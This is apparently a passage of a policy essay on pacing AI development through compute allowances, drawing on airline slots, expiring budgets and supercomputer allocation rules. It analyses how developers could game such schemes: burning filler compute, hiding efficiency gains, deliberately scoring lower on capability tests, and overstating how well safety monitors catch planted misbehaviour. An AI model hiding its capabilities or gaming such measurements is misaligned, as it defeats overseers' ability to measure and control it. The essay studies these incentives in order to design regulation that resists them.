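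The British figure is a count rather than an extrapolation, but the slot rule doesn't explain it well. Fortune reported in March 2022 that 15,000 ghost flights had left Britain between March 2020 and September 2021, or nearly 800 a month. The slot rule was suspended for almost all of that time, and the monthly number didn't change when the rule returned at 50%, so airlines must have had other reasons for most of these flights. National Geographic's *The scandal of 'ghost flights'* (2022) suggests one reason, which is that an airline that cancels a flight owes its passengers a refund or another flight but may owe them nothing if the flight leaves without them. Some planes were presumably also carrying cargo or moving to where the airline needed them.

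The evidence that airlines ran wasteful flights to keep their airport slots comes mainly from one company's statement, made while it was lobbying. Airlines do have an incentive to run such flights, but nobody seems to have measured its effect.

The waivers were sensible because no single airline could trigger one by flying less. But the Commission had to guess demand months ahead, and Lufthansa's appeal for flexibility resembles the Soviet managers' pleas of hardship. A compute regulator could likewise suspend a use requirement during a chip shortage, but developers would probably argue about when the shortage ended.

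### Budgets that expire at the end of the year

The evidence on government spending is much stronger. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) studies purchases by US federal agencies, which generally lose any money they haven't committed by the end of the fiscal year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, so nearly 9% of the year's spending fell in that week, compared with 2% if agencies had spent evenly. In a 2010 draft, Liebman and Mahoney found the surge in all major agencies, using data on every federal contract from 2004 to 2009.

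Their explanation applies even to careful officials. An agency keeps some money in reserve because it doesn't know what emergencies the year will bring. If it has $100 million, holds back $10 million, and nothing goes wrong, it has a few weeks left to spend the $10 million or lose it. The agency is then better off funding a project that yields only 60 cents of value for each dollar than giving the money back.

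To find out whether year-end projects were worse, Liebman and Mahoney used a dataset that tracked the quality of $130 billion of federal information technology projects. In the 2013 version of the paper, they report that year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely than others to have a quality rating below the central value.

One federal agency could carry unused technology money over to the next year, and it had neither the year-end surge in technology spending nor the fall in quality. This is evidence against the explanation that the surge happens because Congress often passes budgets late, leaving fewer months for a year's purchases, since late budgets would affect that agency too. It is only one agency, though, and it may differ from the others in ways unrelated to carry-over. Liebman and Mahoney calibrated a model of spending and estimated that letting agencies carry money over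 would raise welfare by up to 13%, and that intermediate policies would achieve much of that gain.

However, agencies may not accept the offer. Liebman and Mahoney suggest that Congress would have to promise not to take the saved money or cut later budgets because of it, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Otherwise agencies would probably spend the money as before. Carry-over also gives Congress less control and lets officials put off decisions. Banked compute would need the same protection, because developers will avoid building up a large balance if a regulator treats it as a sign that they need less.

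Expiry and updating are separate problems. Agencies would rush to spend an expiring budget even if next year's budget were already fixed, because spending costs them nothing. A developer has to pay to run its chips, so expiry alone would lead it to do some low-value research. It would waste compute outright only if unused compute also reduced its next allowance.

### Supercomputer time

Public supercomputing centres award research projects node-hours, usually for a year. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer. The US Department of Energy allocates most of the computing time on its largest machines through two programmes. INCITE (2025) awards up to 60% of the time on these machines after scientific peer review, and companies can apply. ALCC awards about 30%, for work that fits the department's mission.

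A project that uses its hours too slowly can lose some of them before the year ends. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California compares each project's use with the project's own forecast (NERSC, 2024). The laboratories at Oak Ridge and Argonne, which run the INCITE machines, use fixed percentages instead. In an example from OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility, a project with a million core-hours that has used only 50,000 by 1 May loses up to 285,000 of the rest. The *Pullback Policy* of ALCF, the Argonne facility, lists the same percentages for INCITE projects, but staff there decide each case after talking to the researchers.

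DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets out the cuts for ALCC projects. LUMI's *Resource cut-off policy* (2026) introduced a single check for projects on LUMI, a large shared supercomputer in Finland. NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions* describes the rules at NLR, a US energy laboratory in Colorado. The table compares the three policies.

| Centre or programme | When it checks | Projects at risk | What they lose |
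|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC (2024 rules) | April, July, October | Used less than they had forecast | Half of the shortfall |
| INCITE, at OLCF and ALCF | 1 May | Used less than 15% | Up to 15% or 30% of unused hours |
| INCITE, at OLCF and ALCF | 1 September | Used less than 50% | Up to 33%, 50% or 75% of unused hours |
| ALCC | 1 November 2026 | Used less than 25% | 15% or 25% of unused hours |
| ALCC | 1 March 2027 | Used less than 50% | 25% or 50% of unused hours |
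| LUMI | Six months after the start | Used 40% or less | 40% of the original award |
| NLR | End of each of the first three quarters | Used less than 70% of their forecast | 20% to 80% of the hours forecast so far |

Centres adopted these rules because unused machine time can't be saved for later. DKRZ, the German climate computing centre, tells users in *Can I get my compute time back?* that it awards all the time its machine can deliver and keeps no reserve. If many projects start late, nodes stand idle in spring and everyone queues in autumn. LUMI's stated aim is to avoid the problems that arise when projects plan to use their time in the final months.

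Many NERSC projects start the year slowly. Near the end of the first quarter of 2024, more than half had used less than 8% of their hours, and more than a fifth had used none. But NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* shows that 7.3% of projects had used at least 90% of their original award of GPU time by 1 April, and 23.9% had by 1 October. NERSC returns the hours it reclaims to the Department of Energy's programme managers, who can give them to projects that are running out.

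The practice is old, and at least one programme has made it stricter. Verdier (2005) told users that NERSC would take a quarter of the unused balance from projects that had used less than 25%, and half from those below 10%. An earlier version of the DOE Office of Science's ALCC rules had one check, in January 2025, which could remove at most 25% of the unused hours. The programme now makes two checks, and the later one can remove 50%.

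### How projects can protect their hours

A project just below a usage threshold can gain a lot by running a few pointless jobs. Under LUMI's policy, a project that has used 38 of its 100 units after six months has its total allowance cut to 60, which leaves 22. If it had used three more units on any job, it would have kept its full allowance and had 59 left.

NERSC's 2024 formula avoids such jumps because it cuts a project's allowance by half an hour for each hour of use below the forecast. But in April, July and October, NERSC compared total use to date with the forecast for that date, so the same missing hour could count three times. If the cuts add up, an extra hour of use in the first quarter saves an hour and a half of allowance for a project that stays behind its forecast until October and then needs a lot of time. NLR avoids this by subtracting earlier cuts from later ones.

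A project can also protect its allowance with a cautious forecast. NLR compares two projects that each have 100,000 units and use 9,000 in the first quarter. The one that forecast 25,000 units for that quarter loses 13,750, while the one that forecast 10,000 loses nothing. This is fair to a team that needs a few months to prepare its code, but a team that only wants to avoid cuts can submit the same forecast. A low forecast also wastes less compute than running unneeded jobs to avoid a cut. NERSC intervenes if projects as a whole forecast too much of their use for one quarter.

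Some centres also consider past use when they award the next year's time, which introduces the ratchet effect proper. DKRZ warns that reviewers are hard to convince when a project didn't use its time last year, so it advises users to "always keep one or more jobs in the queue". Researchers can follow this advice by queuing useful work, but those who have none still have a reason to queue something. Sigma2, Norway's national provider, asks projects to explain low use, and its *Reporting of underusage* says that those with unexplained low use may receive less in the next period.

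Most computing centres don't let projects bank unused hours. Sigma2 and NERSC cancel them at the end of the period, though NERSC makes an exception for ALCC projects, whose year ends in June. ARCHER2, the British national service, splits awards into six-month periods and cancels what is left after each, according to its *Technical Assessment Forms*.

### A project that needed fewer hours

A December 2025 email in a mailing list archive at Jefferson Lab, an American physics laboratory, describes something close to the efficient developer's problem. The GlueX experiment was awarded 200,000 node-hours at NERSC for 2025. After tuning its software early in the year, the team processed two full years of data and part of a third with only 86,000 hours. For 2026 it received 50,000 hours, significantly less than it had asked for. The physicist who wrote the email assumed that the low use in 2025 was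 part of the reason.

He wasn't certain of this, and the award was well below the 86,000 hours the team had used, so something else must also have contributed. Perhaps the team had less data left to process or NERSC had more applicants. He also expected the 50,000 hours to be nearly enough, and noted that the team could apply for more if it used them all by summer. But a team that interprets its award this way has a reason to leave its code slow next time, or at least to find more work to run. Another project on the same machine ran out of time, asked for more and received 50,000 extra CPU hours, according to notes posted by CERN.

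### How much do researchers waste?

No centre appears to have published a count of jobs that researchers ran only to protect their hours, but the NERSC figures allow a rough check. On 1 April 2024, about 34% of projects had used 90% of their original GPU award or were on pace to do so by the end of the year. By 1 October, the figure was about 64%. Many projects therefore caught up, which is consistent with either a late rush or the time it takes to prepare a large calculation.

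The remaining 36% were on course to leave more than a tenth of their award unused, in some cases because NERSC had already taken part of it. The hours are free, so these researchers could have used them up at almost no cost. Many didn't, which suggests that the incentive to use up hours is weaker in practice than the formulas imply, perhaps because even a pointless job takes someone's time to set up. AI developers would probably leave less unused, because they have more staff, better automation and a longer list of experiments waiting for chips.

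Deliberate waste would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary inefficiency. *HPC and sustainability* (2026), King's College London's analysis of its own cluster, found that about 42% of jobs reserved several processor cores, and that these jobs most commonly used less than a fifth of the capacity they reserved. The likely reason is code that can't split its work across cores, not an expiring allowance. A regulator that measures use in chip-hours reserved would count all the reserved capacity as used.

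Other centres give researchers less reason to protect their hours. Canada's national system awards a target share of the machine, averaged over the year. In *Allocations and compute scheduling*, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada explains that groups that put off their work are less likely to reach the target, so a late rush gains them little. Projects that run out of hours at NERSC can continue in an "overrun" queue. Empire AI's *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* describes a free queue on a shared AI cluster, where jobs give way to others when the machine is busy. A project that can still get some time after its allowance ends has less need to keep a reserve.

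Empire AI also says it wants projects to use their allowances promptly and the system to stay full. Companies with large clusters face the same choices when they divide chips between teams, but there seems to be no reliable public account of whether AI developers base this on past utilisation.

### When idle capacity is a benefit

For a supercomputing centre, taking back unused hours is worthwhile because an idle node helps nobody. The slot rule keeps runways in use, and without it an airline could also hold unneeded slots just to keep rivals out. But a regulator trying to slow AI development wants developers to use less compute in total, and a rule that puts idle compute to work increases the total.

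The table shows what happens over two years to the developer that has 100 units a year and needs 80 this year and 110 next year. A rival also has 100 units a year and could always use more. The developers can't trade.

| What happens to the 20 spare units | Total use over two years | Useful compute |
|---|---|---|
| They lapse, and the next allowance stays at 100 | 380 | 380 |
| The developer banks them | 390 | 390 |
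| The regulator gives them to the rival | 400 | 400 |
| The next allowance equals this year's use, so the developer burns them | 400 | 380 |

A supercomputing centre would give the spare units to the rival. A pacing regulator should prefer to let them lapse, provided that this doesn't affect any later allowance. Burning them also leaves useful compute at 380, but only if the jobs are worthless, and it costs $20 million. Trading would have the same effect as giving the units to the rival, so the efficiency that economists value in a carbon market would speed up AI research here.

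A reasonable objection is that a regulator that thinks 400 units over two years are safe loses nothing when developers use them all, and could set a lower cap if it wanted less. Unused allowance is also an unreliable limit on compute, because a developer can start using it again whenever a rival pulls ahead. A regulator that counted on 5% of the cap staying unused might find that developers used the whole cap in the year when restraint mattered most. It would do better to set the total at the level it wants and treat any unused compute as a bonus.

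The regulator might also want to give spare units to a use it favours, such as safety research by outside groups. Taking them would again give developers a reason to waste units, because a developer that expected to need its units later in the year would use some up before they could be taken. Paying developers to return units early would avoid this, but some would then ask for more than they needed so they could sell the excess back.

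## AI pacing proposals and their baselines

Public supercomputing centres give scientists compute allowances, but no law in force appears to give one to an AI developer. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Business Standard notes that these laws don't limit how quickly models can improve themselves. The compute thresholds described earlier only determine who has to comply. The Institute for Law & AI says courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of risk even without a formal threshold, which gives developers a mild reason to report less of it.

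Compute allowances for developers exist only as proposals, many of which are vague about how their limits would change. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and thinks policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

### Limits with dates attached

A 2023 proposal called for humanity to keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. That is about 58% a year, which would double the largest permitted run every 18 months. Under the proposal's schedule, the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute had to stay below 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022). This allows 10^24 operations in 2022, about 6 × 10^24 in 2026 and 4 × 10^25 in 2030. GPT-4 appeared in 2023 and took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to outside estimates, which the schedule would not have allowed until 2029.

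Under the schedule, nothing a developer does can change a later limit, so it has no reason to waste compute. If the regulator instead limited only growth, measured from the developer's last run, a developer that skipped a year could train a model only 1.58 times as large as its last, compared with 2.5 times under the schedule. The growth limit would therefore give developers a reason to train at the limit every year, whether or not they needed the model.

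Some readers of the proposal suggested limiting the yearly rise in a basket of benchmark scores, or using the basket to adjust the compute limit. Either change would account for progress from better algorithms, which a compute schedule does not. But the next limit would then depend on scores that developers produce, and a developer that expected a high score to tighten the limit would prefer a lower score.

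Another 2023 proposal, a draft treaty, would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21. Member states would meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. According to the draft, dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms improve, so the reviews would mostly lower the threshold. Wasting compute wouldn't raise a developer's limit, because the threshold is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on past use. But a developer that published a way to train the same system with half the compute would strengthen the case for halving the threshold.

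The US government came closest to imposing real allowances, though on countries rather than developers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which controlled exports of advanced chips. Close allies faced no cap, while countries under arms embargoes, including China, were largely barred from importing the chips. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if they signed a security agreement with Washington. Companies that met security conditions could apply for their own allocations, which rose each quarter to about 320,000 chips after two years.

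These allocations didn't depend on how many chips a country had already bought, so they gave countries no reason to buy chips they didn't need. But the rule had no formula for allocations after 2027. A government that expected Washington to consider past purchases when setting later allocations would have wanted to fill its quota, even if some of the chips went unused.

The question never arose, because the department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. The rule set allocations through the end of 2027, but they lasted four months. The reversal followed a change of government, which caused it, as Laffont and Tirole would have expected. Developers would have good reason to remember it if another administration promised them a fixed compute schedule.

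### Minimum shares that depend on measured capability

In August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter on pacing, the AI Futures Project published what it describes as four tentative options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers.

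A longer-lasting option is the pair of minimum shares described earlier, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities research. Small changes in the minimums therefore have a large effect on capabilities research. If the government measured a faster rise in capability than it wanted and raised the customer share from 70% to 72%, a developer with 100 units of compute would have three units for capabilities research instead of five.

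That gives developers a strong reason to look less capable. If the government responded to the most capable model in the industry, the incentive would fall mainly on the leading developer, because a follower's test results wouldn't affect the response. The leader would have slightly less to lose if the same minimum shares applied to everyone, since its rivals would lose research compute too.

The AI Futures Project proposes several safeguards against gaming. It would include private benchmarks in the measure of capability, and it expects auditors to detect models that underperform on purpose. To prevent a company from asking an outside customer to generate training data and send it back, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Publication is meant to stop companies from passing off capabilities research as safety research, because a company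 that did so would pay for the compute and share the benefit with its rivals.

These answers deal fairly well with a company that breaks the rules or mislabels its work, but a company could still delay work on its promising ideas until after each measurement.

The safety share has a similar problem. The AI Futures Project would start it at about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if companies used it all for capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and then raise the share to about 25%.

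With the customer share at 70%, that step would cut a developer's capabilities research from 25 units to five. At $3 million a unit, as in earlier examples, the lost 20 units would be worth $60 million a year. A developer that wanted to avoid that loss could choose dull safety projects and let the trial produce disappointing results. It could also include capabilities progress in the published work, but that would help its rivals.

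The proposal offers a partial remedy by letting companies instead donate the compute to outside safety organisations, which would want the trial to succeed. The government could also fix the dates of the increases in advance and stop them only for reasons that no single company controls.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional version. It would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to move resources away from them once they cross a threshold. Companies would face no restriction before then, so their incentive to hide how much of their research their own models do would be strongest just below the threshold.

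### A cap on the research share

Larsen and Dean propose a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. The cap doesn't depend on past use, so it creates no ratchet effect. But because it is a share of the company's current total compute, the company can raise its allowance by increasing that total.

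Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and may use 15% of its total for capabilities research. If it keeps 20 units of old chips instead of scrapping them, its total rises to 120 units and its research limit rises from 15 to 18. Larsen and Dean's example accounts include idle compute in the total, so the old chips would count without running. If a regulator excluded idle compute, the developer could still make the chips count by running them for customers at a very low price. A limit in absolute units would avoid this, but someone would then have to decide how many units each developer gets.

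Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year's delay to develop a more durable policy. If that policy set absolute allowances, the audited records from the interim scheme would be the obvious source for the starting baselines. A developer that expected this would want those records to show as much compute as possible. The law could reduce this incentive by naming a reference year that had already ended.

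The same problem could discourage voluntary restraint. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, although smaller research continued. A law that later based allowances on compute used in those months would penalise Anthropic for waiting.

### Making developers wait to use new models

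The AI Futures Project's alternative to minimum shares would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a variant in which companies could use newer models that were no more capable than those they had trained nine months before.

Either way, what a developer trains now determines what it may use nine months later. A model it wants for research in October has to be finished by January. The developer therefore has a reason to finish training runs early, perhaps on older chips or before its data are ready, and to save copies at regular intervals so that one is always old enough. A developer can protect a compute baseline by running worthless calculations, but it can protect its future access to more capable models only by building them sooner, which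 is the opposite of what a pacing rule is for.

Competition already pushes developers to finish early, so the extra effect may be small in an ordinary year. It would probably be largest between the rule's announcement and its start, when any model finished quickly would begin to age. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a finished model. If more training reset a model's age, developers would stop improving older models, including their safety. If it didn't, a developer could finish a rough version, spend nine months improving it, and then use the improved model at once.

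The AI Futures Project would leave out exemptions for safety research and monitoring if they made the rule too easy to game. It also suggests adjusting the details of its other options according to measured capability, as with the minimum shares. If a strong test result could turn nine months into twelve, developers would have a reason to hide capabilities as well as to rush.

Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates assume that the wait applies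 to every small improvement.

A developer could avoid a required wait if the rule covered only large improvements and compared each model with the one before. Suppose a model counts as significantly more capable if it scores ten points higher on some index. A developer could train five models, each nine points better than the last, and gain 45 points without waiting. The regulator could stop this by comparing each new model with the best one that has already completed its wait.

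Elifland and romeo rate compute caps as similar to waiting rules or slightly better, and would ideally combine them, since a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more effect later. The cap would also put a different pressure on a developer than the wait does, because rushing to finish one model would leave less research compute for everything else.

### Limits on capability and risk

In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits on what models can do instead of how much compute goes into them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers wouldn't cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. He gave no starting value, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

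Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

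Perplexity depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. Suppose the −ln(p) values for a passage add up to 2,000. If the passage has 1,000 tokens, the average is 2 and the perplexity is about 7.4. If another developer's system splits the same passage into 1,250 tokens with the same total, the average is 1.6 and the perplexity is about 5.0. A developer could therefore make its model look weaker by using longer tokens. Measuring the loss per character would fix this, but the developer might still influence which text the regulator used.

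A developer could also comply with a perplexity limit and still make progress that perplexity doesn't measure. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the metric covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. By OpenAI's figures, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed almost all of that progress. Developers who reached the limit would presumably move compute to those later stages.

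OpenAI's limits would loosen as safety methods improve. That seems to reverse the ratchet effect, because a developer that demonstrates better monitoring earns better terms. The developer would have reason to improve its monitoring, but also to exaggerate how good it is. The milestone would also have to be specific and fixed beforehand. Suppose a regulator requires monitors to catch 90% of planted misbehaviour, and one developer's monitors catch 97%. If the regulator then requires 97% for the next limit, the developer would have been better off reporting 91%. Developers would then have a reason to hide how well their safety methods work, which may be worse than hiding spare compute.

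Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, the last of which is pacing. UA.News reports that he describes two ways to do it. The law could limit the compute that companies spend on advancing capabilities, or it could block models that exceed certain capability levels without matching safety measures. He prefers the second and would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, notes that the essay gives no values.

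Capability thresholds remove the incentive to waste compute, because a developer gains nothing by using more. They depend on honest measurement, and a developer just above a threshold has the same reason to hide its capabilities as one facing higher minimum shares. Lifland prefers compute caps. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't see how to specify one that a determined company couldn't easily game.

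In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how much each company contributes to existential risk, and the government might require that contribution to stay below, for example, 1% a month. A company with a strong safety case could then move faster, and companies would gain from using safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient. The project admits that companies would pressure assessors to rate their systems as safe.

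One proposed way to choose the limit is to ask what level of risk the US could achieve on its own, then adjust the limit as evidence arrives, including evidence about China. This resembles Soviet planning from the achieved level, because a company that showed it could operate at a risk of 0.4% a month would give the government a reason to lower everyone's limit. Letting companies keep part of any improvement for a fixed number of years, as utilities do under a rolling carry-over, would weaken the incentive to hold back improvements, but the government would have to tolerate risk it knew was avoidable.

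### What it costs to burn compute

In the earlier examples, a unit of filler (work done only to use up an allowance) costs $1 million and protects an allowance worth $3 million. Filler may cost much less for a developer with idle chips, because the developer has already paid for the chips and only the electricity is extra.

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the cost of filler, but it can be roughly estimated. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Suppose it uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. An hour of filler then costs about 11 cents. If the developer could have rented the chip out for $2 an hour, that is about 6% of the rental price. The added cost is a little lower, since an idle chip uses some electricity anyway.

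If the cost of burning a unit fell from $1 million to $200,000, several of the safeguards described earlier would stop working for developers that can't trade. A unit burned before a single tight year protects allowance worth $680,000 under partial updating with a weight of 0.25, and $545,000 under a five-year average, so the developer would burn it under either rule. A fixed schedule would need to be much more credible, because a 1% chance each year that the regulator will reset baselines to the latest use makes a burned unit worth about $270,000 if allowances stay scarce.

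Filler is cheap only when the chips would otherwise be idle. A total cap can leave a developer with unused allowance and idle chips between large training runs, or at times of day when few customers are online. Under a cap that applies only to capabilities research, the developer could use those chips to serve customers. Spending an hour of chip time on filler would then cost it $2 in lost revenue instead of 11 cents in electricity, provided there were customers to serve. This is a point in favour of Larsen and Dean's approach, even if a later scheme used past research compute as a baseline.

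### Work done early

AI developers can do much of next year's computing in advance, whereas a factory would have to store any steel it made early, and an airline can't fly next summer's passengers this winter. Developers can generate and filter training data, run experiments to choose a model's design, or start a training run early and save the partly trained model. The results take up very little storage space.

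The developer described earlier can use 100 units this year but needs only 80, and it needs 110 next year. If next year's allowance stays at 100, it can do ten units of next year's work now. It then uses 90 this year and 100 next year, and gets everything done. If next year's allowance equals this year's use, it does 15 units of next year's work now instead. It then uses 95 this year and receives 95 next year, which is exactly what it needs. It has no reason to run filler, and the auditors would find only useful work.

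Moving work between years is better for the developer than wasting compute, but it means that a pacing regulator's tight year restricts the developer less than it appears to. Under the fixed allowance, the developer would have used 180 units over the two years and left ten units of work undone if it had not moved any work. By moving work, it uses 190 units.

The AI Futures Project names early data generation as one of the biggest pitfalls of its proposed pause. A company could build up data for later use while its engineers kept making models more efficient to run, so training might resume from a stronger position. A regulator could count the compute against the allowance for the period in which the company uses the results. If a developer used 15 units of compute to generate data in December and trained on that data in March, the 15 units would count against the new year's allowance. Larsen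 and Dean propose logs that record whether a model's outputs are used in training, which would let a regulator apply this rule to generated data. The rule would be much harder to apply to experiments, because there is no clear date on which a developer uses what it learned.

### Telling filler from research

Counting compute is the easier part of an auditor's job. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and how it is split between training and running models, among the things inspectors can verify now or soon.

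Deciding what a job was for is harder, and how hard depends on whether a company wants to understate or overstate its research. Under a 15% cap on capabilities research, every company wants to understate it, so auditors can concentrate on research hidden in other categories. Under an allowance based on past research compute, a company short of allowance wants to understate its research, while one with spare allowance wants to overstate it. Auditors would have to look for both, sometimes at the same company in different months.

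Most work on measurement assumes that companies want to report less compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards that would reduce gaming without discouraging work that lowers risk. It deals with legal thresholds, where reporting a low figure spares a company some duties. A baseline set from past use gives companies a reason to report more, because any safety work counted as use raises their allowance, and so does overstating that work.

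Larsen and Dean would have companies publish their accounts about every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to compute. If 5% of that compute were filler, a sample of 30 would include at least one filler project about 79% of the time, and if 10% were filler, about 96% of the time. But reviewers might not recognise a filler project in the sample. A developer could have its own models write the code, the research question and a plausible explanation of why the experiment failed. Since many honest experiments also fail, the record could look normal.

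Auditors could look for crude signs of filler, such as jobs that repeat earlier ones, results that nobody opened, or a rise in research compute just before a baseline period ends. These checks would catch careless filler, but not real experiments that the company itself thought unpromising.

Larsen and Dean think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even when companies try hard to mislead auditors. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%. They also warn that a company's figures can drift in its favor without anyone deciding to lie, particularly for compute rented from other firms and for research that is hard to classify.

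### Keeping better algorithms secret

A cap on compute becomes looser as algorithms improve, so a regulator may want to adjust it. Suppose the regulator wants each developer to have the equivalent of 100 units at today's efficiency. It sets the allowance at 100 divided by measured efficiency, where today's efficiency is 1. A developer's effective compute, meaning what its allowance can achieve, is then

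100 × true efficiency / measured efficiency

If a developer with an allowance of 100 units finds a method that doubles its efficiency and the regulator measures the gain correctly, the allowance falls to 50 and the developer's effective compute stays at 100. If the developer hides the method, it keeps its 100 units and its effective compute rises to 200. A developer can therefore exceed the intended limit by the same factor as the efficiency gain it hides.

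Basing the adjustment on average efficiency across the industry changes the result, as the table shows for four developers that start out equal.

| What happens to the new method | Allowance per developer | Inventor's effective compute | Each rival's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inventor hides it | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| The regulator learns of it and cuts the inventor's allowance | 50 for the inventor, 100 for rivals | 100 | 100 |
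| The regulator learns of it and adjusts for the industry average | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| The rivals learn of it too | 50 | 100 | 100 |

If the baseline is an industry average, an inventor that discloses its method to the regulator loses a fifth of its effective compute but still has twice as much as each rival. A developer that cares mainly about its lead would therefore lose little by disclosing, as long as the regulator kept the method confidential. The inventor loses its whole advantage only if the method reaches its rivals. Developers already keep methods secret for that reason, so it is hard for a regulator to tell ordinary trade secrecy from an attempt to protect an allowance.

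Auditors inside the company would not necessarily settle the matter either. Thezvi writes that companies that promised evaluators employee-like access have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. The most valuable part of that property is presumably the methods a regulator would need to know about.

Testing the finished model could reveal improvements without anyone explaining them. An employee of the evaluation organisation METR, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, prefers perplexity to compute alone as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. If a developer reached last year's perplexity with 60 units of compute instead of 100, an auditor would know that its methods had improved. The developer could hide this by adding 40 units of filler to the training run, and would lose little by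 doing so if the chips were otherwise idle. Adjusting allowances for efficiency could therefore give developers a reason to add filler even under a scheme that ignored past use.

### One developer over five years

Suppose a developer starts with an allowance of 100 units and could make good use of 80 units in the first year, then 130, 140, 210 and 270 in the next four years. It can't trade or bank allowances. Under a fixed schedule, its allowance grows by 25% a year however much it uses. Under a use-based rule, each allowance is 25% above the previous year's use. The table shows its compute use under each rule, with the allowance in brackets and figures rounded.

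| Year | Useful work available | Fixed schedule | Use-based rule, no filler | Use-based rule, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 (100) | 80 (100) | 100 (100), including 20 filler |
| 2 | 130 | 125 (125) | 100 (100) | 125 (125) |
| 3 | 140 | 140 (156) | 125 (125) | 156 (156), including 16 filler |
| 4 | 210 | 195 (195) | 156 (156) | 195 (195) |
| 5 | 270 | 244 (244) | 195 (195) | 244 (244) |
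| Total use | | 784 | 657 | 821 |
| Total useful work | | 784 | 657 | 784 |

With filler, the developer does as much useful work as under the fixed schedule but uses 36 more units. Without it, the developer loses 128 units of useful work over the five years because it was careful in the first year. If burning a unit costs $1 million and each unit of allowance is worth $3 million, the filler costs about $33 million in first-year money and returns about $293 million. If burning a unit costs $200,000, the filler costs about $7 million.

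A regulator that ignored the developer's response would expect the use-based rule to hold compute to 657 units, compared with 784 under the fixed schedule, and might choose it for that reason. With that response, compute would reach 821 units, all logged as research.

Banking would also bring the total to 821 units, because the developer would use its spare allowance from the first and third years in the others, but all 821 units would go to useful work. The fixed schedule therefore slows the developer most if unused allowance lapses.

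This result depends on the developer believing that the regulator will keep to the schedule. Suppose the developer thinks the regulator might abandon it after the third year and base the fourth year's allowance on the third year's use, with growth of 25% as before. Using up the 16 spare units on filler in the third year would then cost $16 million and protect 20 units of allowance in the fourth year and 25 in the fifth, worth about $118 million at the time. The developer would do this if it put the chance of a reset above about one in seven. If filler cost $200,000 a unit instead of $1 million, the threshold would be about one in 36.
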